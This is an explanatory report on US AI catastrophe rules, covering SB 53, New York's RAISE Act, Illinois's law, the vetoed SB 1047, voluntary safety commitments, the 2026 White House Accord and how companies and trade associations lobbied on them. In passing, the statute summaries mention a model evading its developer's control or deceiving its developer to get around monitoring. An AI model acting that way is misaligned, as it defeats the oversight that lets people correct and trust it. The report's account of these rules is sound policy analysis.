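# What AI companies' policy teams and trade associations advocate on AI catastrophe rules

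## Catastrophe provisions and the people who speak for AI companies

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and those that make the chips these systems run on, try to shape the rules that governments are writing for the systems. They send letters to legislators, testify at hearings, meet officials in private, fund associations to argue for them and spend money on elections. Much of this effort concerns catastrophe provisions, which are legal duties aimed at rare, very large harms from AI, such as mass deaths or damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A ban on biased hiring software is not a catastrophe provision, even if the bias is serious.

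By October 2026 three US states had enacted laws of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) and, as of December 2026, is the only one of the three in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and its duties begin in stages in 2027 and 2028.

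### Where the statutes draw the line

The California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how the harm comes about. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The AI model must also do one of three things:

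- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not count lost equity value as damage to property, so it would not cover a trading model that wiped a trillion dollars off share prices. It also would not cover a model that merely repeated weapons information already public in much the same form. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois copied it almost word for word.

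The rules apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Computing power stands in for capability, and revenue for the means to comply, but neither measures danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to this kind of threshold when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, saying that a smaller model might prove just as dangerous. Outsiders also struggle to tell which companies have crossed the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, cited public estimates from May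 2026 that put only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Yet Anthropic, which had no model on that list, had already told California legislators that SB 53 would govern developers like itself.

### From publishing a document to asking permission

Catastrophe provisions range from disclosure requirements to a government veto. The mildest is a duty to publish a safety framework, the document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 sets no standard for the tests. Developers need only "explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill. But a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before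 the law, the promises in these frameworks were voluntary commitments that no court or regulator could enforce as a legal duty. The developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A duty to report incidents adds a deadline that the company does not choose. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for an ordinary report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California requires a report on the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if the theft results in death or injury. It can require one before anyone is hurt if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test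 and materially raises catastrophic risk.

Whistleblower protection lets employees report dangers through a channel that management does not control. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing an employee who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It does not cover contractors, including outside testers.

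An independent audit goes further by having an outside body check whether the developer follows its safety framework or the law. Of the three states, only Illinois requires one, every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the bill's first chamber, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that auditors confirm that companies comply with their own standards, which means a developer that consistently follows a weak framework could pass.

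Under all these duties, the company still decides whether to release a model. A duty of care lets a court judge that decision afterwards. SB 1047 would have required companies to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that, after the veto, several state efforts moved away from liability and towards transparency. In SB 53, the phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, which carry no penalty.

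None of the three states requires government approval before a model is released. Illinois comes close in form, because from 2027 a large frontier developer may not operate there unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. But the filing covers ownership and business information and involves no judgement on whether a model is safe. CSIS recounts that the White House briefly considered a review before release in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The executive order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme.

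The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does such testing. By June 2026 it had agreements to evaluate models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Many proposals would enlarge its role. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would send incident reports to CAISI and let its director order extra audits. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's 2026 policy framework would make CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

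### Who speaks for a company

In-house policy staff do most of the detailed work. They read draft bills, propose wording, write formal letters and direct hired lobbyists. Executives have a larger audience and usually speak more loosely, so a chief executive's call for "regulation" in an interview may commit the company to less than a paragraph in a staff letter does. Investors, especially venture capital firms, speak for the companies they fund, which may include start-ups far from the frontier, and their interests can differ from those of the largest developers. Political committees try to influence elections. A super PAC, for instance, may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give to candidates, and its advertisements need not mention AI.

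Trade associations, which companies fund to lobby on their shared interests, make it harder to tell what any one company wants. The official list of positions on SB 53 in September 2025 included only one frontier developer, Anthropic, which supported the bill. Nine business groups, among them TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it outright or unless legislators amended it. An association can take a position that some of its members dislike, or one that members hold but would rather not put their names to. Its letter is therefore weak evidence of any one member's position.

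### What each record can prove

A signed letter on a numbered bill is the best available evidence of a company's or trade association's position, because it ties a named body to a particular text on a particular date. Testimony is nearly as good because legislators can question witnesses, though witnesses can answer in generalities. Companies often respond to government consultations before any bill exists, so their responses show general preferences and may not predict their views of an actual clause. US federal lobbying disclosures show which bills a company lobbied on and its total lobbying spending, but not which side it took. Press accounts of private lobbying can reveal requests that a company never made publicly, but they often rely on unnamed sources, and a reader needs to know who saw the request and whether the company disputes it.

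Even official lists of a bill's supporters and opponents can omit or simplify positions. Under the California State Senate's *Position Letters*, a committee notice from 2020, staff recorded "support if amended" as no position and "oppose unless amended" as opposition. Another California State Senate committee allows its staff to note only letters clearly marked "Support" or "Oppose" on the current version of a bill. A company that offered qualified support could therefore be missing from the list. Lists can also be out of date. The SB 53 analysis included a warning that some groups might not have had time to respond to amendments printed the week before.

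### The scale of positions

Positions on a bill range from "oppose" to "support", with "oppose unless amended" and "support if amended" in between. Conditional support means a position of the form "we will support this bill if these provisions change". For the two middle positions, the condition is usually more informative than the label. For example, a company that will support a bill if the audit clause is removed wants the same text as one that will oppose the bill unless that clause is removed.

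A single letter can also include some conditions that would weaken a bill and others that would broaden it. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly opposed SB 53 unless amended. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty and for more flexible incident deadlines, both of which would have weakened the bill. They also objected that the revenue threshold exempted small developers of dangerous models, which, taken at face value, is an argument for wider coverage.

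A company's statement that it supports AI regulation does not show which provisions it accepts. Suppose a bill requires a published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours and an annual independent audit. Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, both announce that they support AI regulation. Alder accepts the framework but wants 30 days to report incidents and wants the audit removed. Birch accepts all three requirements but would oppose adding a duty of care. Newspapers report both companies as supporters, but a legislator seeking support for the audit requirement has only Birch.

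### How to recognise dilution

Dilution is a change to a bill that reduces its coverage, duties, outside checking, speed of reporting or penalties. Readers can identify it by comparing two versions of the bill on those five points. SB 53 is a convenient example because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes legislators made between the version it passed in summer 2025 and the September version.

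| Comparison | SB 53, summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large developers above $100 million in revenue | Heavier duties only above $500 million |
| What they must do | Publish risk assessments of models in internal use | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Who checks | Independent auditors, from 2030 | No audit duty |
| How fast they report | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
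| What a breach costs | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |

The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This is unusually direct evidence of a motive, but the staff did not say whose concern led to which cut.

Amendments seldom only weaken or only strengthen a bill. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The enacted law lowered it to more than 50, which widened coverage. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and kept the 72-hour deadline. They also added a transparency report that the original lacked, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Comparing texts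 can show that a bill was diluted, but not what would have happened without the changes. SB 1047, for example, was far stronger on paper than SB 53 but never became law.

### Preemption, liability and capture

Federal preemption means that a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Its effect depends on what, if anything, replaces them. OpenAI's 2026 framework would write the three states' laws into federal law before overriding them, while a ban on state rules alone would leave no rules in their place. States can also override local rules, as SB 53 does for rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

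Liability rules determine who pays for harm. The Illinois audit law gives victims no new right to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so they must rely on claims under other laws. A liability limit removes some of those claims, often only if the developer meets certain conditions. For example, a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer that published its safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

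Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. A company that wins an amendment it asked for has shown influence, but this is capture only if the public was worse off as a result. Capture can also produce strict rules, since a large developer may welcome a costly duty that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

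## Voluntary safety commitments

Before any American state passed a catastrophe provision, the largest AI developers had promised governments some of what those laws would later require. California's requirement to publish a safety framework, for example, gives legal force to a promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024. A voluntary commitment is therefore a kind of policy position, because it shows legislators which duties a company will accept, at least while they are not binding.

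### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed eight commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Four of the commitments bear directly on catastrophes, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*:

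- testing models for dangers, with outsiders as well as staff, in areas that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking and autonomous control of systems;
- telling governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards;
- protecting unreleased model weights from thieves, including insiders;
- rewarding outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.

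The rest dealt with watermarks for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

The promises covered only future models. In July the companies applied them to models more powerful than any the industry had released, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others named as benchmarks. The promises would not have applied to a trailing company's new model if it only matched the leaders. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so even a trailing company's next flagship was covered.

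The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. It had never set up a way to monitor them.

### The Seoul commitments and testing agreements

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories outside the United States included Mistral in France, Zhipu in China, and Samsung and Naver in South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

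That last promise appears stricter than anything in SB 53. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop.

Four more companies, including Nvidia, signed later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one, long after the deadline. The count is also weak evidence of the frameworks' quality, since a vague framework counts as much as a demanding one.

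CAISI's testing agreements give an outside body direct access to a company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. Three more developers had joined them by June 2026, but Meta and Nvidia had not. The agreements do not give CAISI the power to stop a release.

The White House shared the outline of its security framework, the newest voluntary testing scheme, with a handful of technology companies in August 2026 but did not publish the details, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept its commitments. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release them, and the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the text.

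### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is just the president's preferred name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft had both signed voluntary commitments in 2023, but neither signed the accord. Amazon's Jeff Bezos did attend the White House lunch that day.

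Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The Accord calls for four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

The administration then created a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. On 3 December its members met the signatories and set dates. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place. A Reuters report, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives these terms:

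- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. It also announces how it will introduce internal controls, meant to ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by the same day to review compliance.

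The wording is weakest for the board committee, since a company only has to aim for the date and could miss it without breaking the commitment. The Accord calls for audits sooner than the Illinois law does, but the law includes rules on the auditor's independence and access to documents. Reuters reported no such rules for the Accord, and no duty to publish the results. "Hire an external auditor" could mean a thorough inspection or a brief review by a friendly consultant.

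### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough check so far on the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

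The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The table lists the scores of the main frontier developers and Nvidia alongside their other promises.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | CAISI testing agreement by June 2026 | Accord, 2026 | Score on 2023 promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
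| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 73.3% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No | 66.7% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | Yes | Later | Not listed | Yes | 50.0% |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not scored |

The companies did worst on some of the promises that matter most for catastrophes. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. (The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger on the list. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing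 information with the government, which they got because of their testing agreements. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities was 34%, and eight companies scored zero, which is surprising because a reward works only if people know about it.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting involved publishing evidence of what the companies did. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each indicator on weights, so some disclosure was possible.

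In other respects the scoring was generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or visual models, and those marks raised the overall average.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this trade association in July 2023 to work on the safe development of frontier models, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Membership helped companies earn one of the 30 points, for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but this explains little of the gap. The Forum also publishes technical reports, partly to help companies carry out their commitments. However, its members were among the richest and most closely watched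 developers before they joined, and they might have scored well without it.

The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months between signing and the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the promises. If so, signing did not cause their good practice. The study cannot test this because it scored companies only once, after they had signed.

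An earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä reached similar conclusions. In 2024 she asked the seven original signatories how they had met each promise, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies had made progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but much less on information sharing, reporting by outsiders and public reporting.

For future commitments, Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, promises tailored to each kind of company, and evidence the public can verify. The December dates are more precise than anything in the 2023 text. On 1 January 2027 anyone can ask Meta or Nvidia to name its auditor, but it is less clear whether the public will ever learn what the auditor found.

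### A step towards law or a substitute for it

Endorsing voluntary commitments can be seen as a step towards law. On this view, once a company publishes a safety framework, legislators know that the task is possible and roughly what it costs. They can write the company's terms into law, and the company will struggle to call the duty unworkable. SB 53 followed this path. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models works in a related way, since signing it is optional but the duties behind it are law.

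Turning voluntary commitments into law has two weaknesses. Companies may accept a practice but still resist its enforcement. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, argued that the bill would have required what companies had already promised, yet several of them opposed it. Codifying existing practice also tends to add little to it. SB 53 made a voluntary practice mandatory without making it much more demanding.

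On the opposite view, the endorsement takes the place of a law. A promise reassures people who would otherwise demand regulation, so they press less hard and the stricter rule never comes. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this mechanism in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). Their experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies restrained themselves through voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking tougher government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

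The result is troubling because activists and officials follow the subject closely, so one might have expected them to be hard to placate. A sincere promise from a company could also weaken the demand for law just as much as a cynical one.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. The effect was strongest with full participation, but Amazon, Microsoft and all foreign developers have not joined the Accord. Pollution is also easier to observe. Voters can eventually learn whether a factory's emissions fell, but a year without an AI catastrophe is likely whether the controls are good or useless. The environmental experiments cannot show whether this difference would make people more sceptical of AI companies' promises or let an empty promise reassure them for longer.

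Another limitation is that the experiments measured how people respond to a voluntary programme, not how legislation changes. A drop in public demand for regulation matters most in an election or a close vote, and less when a single senator can stop a bill, as one did on the day the companies signed the Accord.

### 29 September 2026

That Tuesday Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection can block a bill under this procedure, and Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). There was no vote, so the outcome doesn't show how many senators supported the bill.

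Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. The 30-day deadline for ordinary incidents is longer than the deadline in any of the three state laws. The bill went much further on access and standards than the Accord, under which companies choose their own auditors and write their own controls.

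Several people at the White House that day treated the companies' promises as a reason not to legislate, or at least not yet. Speaker Mike Johnson resisted calls for regulation and pointed instead to the industry's "statement of principles". Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said they were "outstanding people". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

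This fits the substitute view well, except that it was mostly politicians who substituted the pact for regulation. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described the industry's warnings meeting reluctance in Washington. The task force is meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). An administration that dislikes regulation might have declined to regulate even without the one-page pact, although the pact gave it a reason to cite.

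Cruz did not mention the Accord in his stated reasons either. He told the Senate that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He was negotiating a rival bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a draft of it would have imposed a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. But those talks had stalled before anyone signed the Accord. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early that morning that the committee would not act before the November election. The Accord could have caused that delay only if the prospect of it was already influencing the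 negotiators, and no public evidence shows that it was.

The bill's supporters did not soften their position either. Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Two days later Warner said he would keep pushing the bill. A voluntary pact is least likely to sway committed sponsors. The experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz give more reason to worry about undecided legislators, and nobody has measured how the Accord affected those legislators.

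Some evidence from the same day also supports the view that voluntary commitments are a step towards law. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, similarly described convening the industry, finding out which self-imposed rules it can work within, and perhaps building a certification from them. Neither the Accord nor Tillis set a date, and rules based on what the industry says it can work within would probably require less of it than Warner's bill did.

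### What the signatories said about the bill

Neither Roll Call nor Belmore reports a position on Warner's bill from any of the six signatories. This is not evidence that they opposed the bill or were content to see it fail. The bill did not yet have a number when Warner brought it to the floor, and a company may have had no time to respond or may have given its views in private. Signing the Accord does not reveal a company's position on the bill either, because a company can consistently promise to hire an auditor and support a law that requires government access.

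The companies' statements on related subjects differ considerably. OpenAI, which stated in 2026 that voluntary commitments were not enough, had gone furthest towards asking Congress for a law. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that it was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, and LaCasse reports that the company emailed congressional offices the same day urging them to act. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of the Commerce Committee talks. Those talks concerned Cruz and Klobuchar's bill, however, and a company that supports a federal law that overrides state laws may or may not support Warner's bill.

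Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", which implies that more should follow, but he named no bill. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke about the agreed layers of auditing and the need to build public confidence. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that trust is earned through safety. Neither Zuckerberg's remarks nor Huang's commit their companies to any legal duty. For Google and xAI, the accounts of that day record only that they signed the Accord.

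## Opposition to a binding bill: California's SB 1047

Five of the Accord's six signatories had taken a position two years earlier on California's SB 1047, a bill that would have bound them. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

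Legislators amended the bill repeatedly, and several of the letters criticize clauses that later versions dropped. An objection that was fair to an earlier version can therefore be wrong about the one that reached Newsom.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing power cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, except for inflation adjustments. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated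 in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill would have applied first to the next generation.

The bill named four kinds of "critical harm":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
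- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write and publish a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care throughout and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court asks what a careful company would have done. Under SB 1047, the court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it,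 and how it compared with those of developers with similar models.

A full shutdown meant stopping training and switching off every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's machines. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted report. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

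Only the attorney general could sue under the bill's main enforcement clause. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. Those penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court for an order against a violation before anyone was hurt.

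### Opponents and supporters

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He based his case almost entirely on the claim that such rules should be federal. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, had written in June that the bill demanded compliance with standards that did not exist and put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

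The business associations were blunter. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and warned that they would deter small firms from using open-source models. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition that opposed the bill from spring to autumn. On 6 September, CalChamber (2024), TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and eleven other groups requested a veto and objected to the liability rules, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks. NetChoice (2024), the Chamber of Progress and six other groups also urged a veto, arguing that the law should punish misuse rather than regulate development.

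The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener the most detailed legal criticism on 2 August. It argued that the $100 million threshold would soon catch start-ups, several of which had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to money spent on one training run, not money raised. Wiener told such critics that the bill "doesn't cover startups", although a start-up that spent $100 million on a model had no exemption. The Chamber of Progress (2024) had earlier predicted that the bill would entrench the largest developers. The opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI is some evidence against that prediction, although a dominant company may prefer no law to one that favours it.

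Elon Musk's company xAI supported the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, some of which opposed the bill, signed a letter to Newsom supporting it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

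Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that year, valued the bill's whistleblower protections. He told reporters that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, and that the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. The Markup found that the large companies said little about the whistleblower clauses, even in their long letters.

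### A state law on national security

OpenAI argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them, and that states competing for the same few experts would leave everyone worse prepared. It also said the federal government was already acting, through President Biden's executive order, the White House commitments and bills in Congress. OpenAI concluded that states should keep to subjects such as biased hiring, deepfakes and data centres, which would leave them with no catastrophe provisions.

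Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. His doubt has held up better than OpenAI's third premise. A later administration rescinded the executive order, the commitments were not binding, and Senator Warner's bill was still failing on the Senate floor in September 2026. The point about expertise is stronger, but the bill partly addressed it by requiring the state's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. California would still have needed people able to judge a developer's tests in court.

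Wiener also replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", which is nearly right. OpenAI objected to California running the safety protocols, enforcement by the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models that would approve the state's regulations, but it did not criticize their content. It did not mention the audits, the penalties or the shutdown requirement, and it proposed no new wording.

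Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), however, reports that Wiener also said OpenAI had acknowledged that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". If he said this, he overstated OpenAI's position, because Kwon's letter contains no such statement. OpenAI said only that it supported the intent behind some provisions, especially the focus on safe development.

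### Rules before standards

Meta and two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), also argued that the bill was premature because there were no agreed tests for catastrophic risk yet. Without an agreed standard, a company cannot show that it has complied, and a court cannot judge whether it has. NetChoice added that the harms were "entirely theoretical", so waiting would do little damage.

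The companies had weakened part of this argument by promising the White House and the Seoul summit that they would test for such dangers. But the bill would also have made them answer in court for the adequacy of their tests, which they had not promised to do.

A better reply is that negligence law often works without a fixed standard. The bill let courts compare a developer with its peers, so expectations would have risen as the science improved. Critics could fairly answer that the first few defendants would not have learned what "reasonable" meant until they lost their cases.

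NetChoice's claim that the harms were theoretical was weaker. It cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if true, that finding does not address people using models to build weapons or attack power grids, which the bill mostly covered. Anthropic predicted in the same month that serious misuse could become possible within one to three years. Its Mythos model, which is skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, appeared within two years. That skill is not itself a catastrophe, but a law passed in 2024 would have been in force by the time the model appeared.

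### Liability for other people's misuse

The trade associations argued hardest about misuse. They argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what strangers did with their models, which developers cannot control, and that nobody should be held responsible for harm they could not prevent. CalChamber compared this to requiring an engine maker to guarantee that no one will ever build a dangerous car around its engine.

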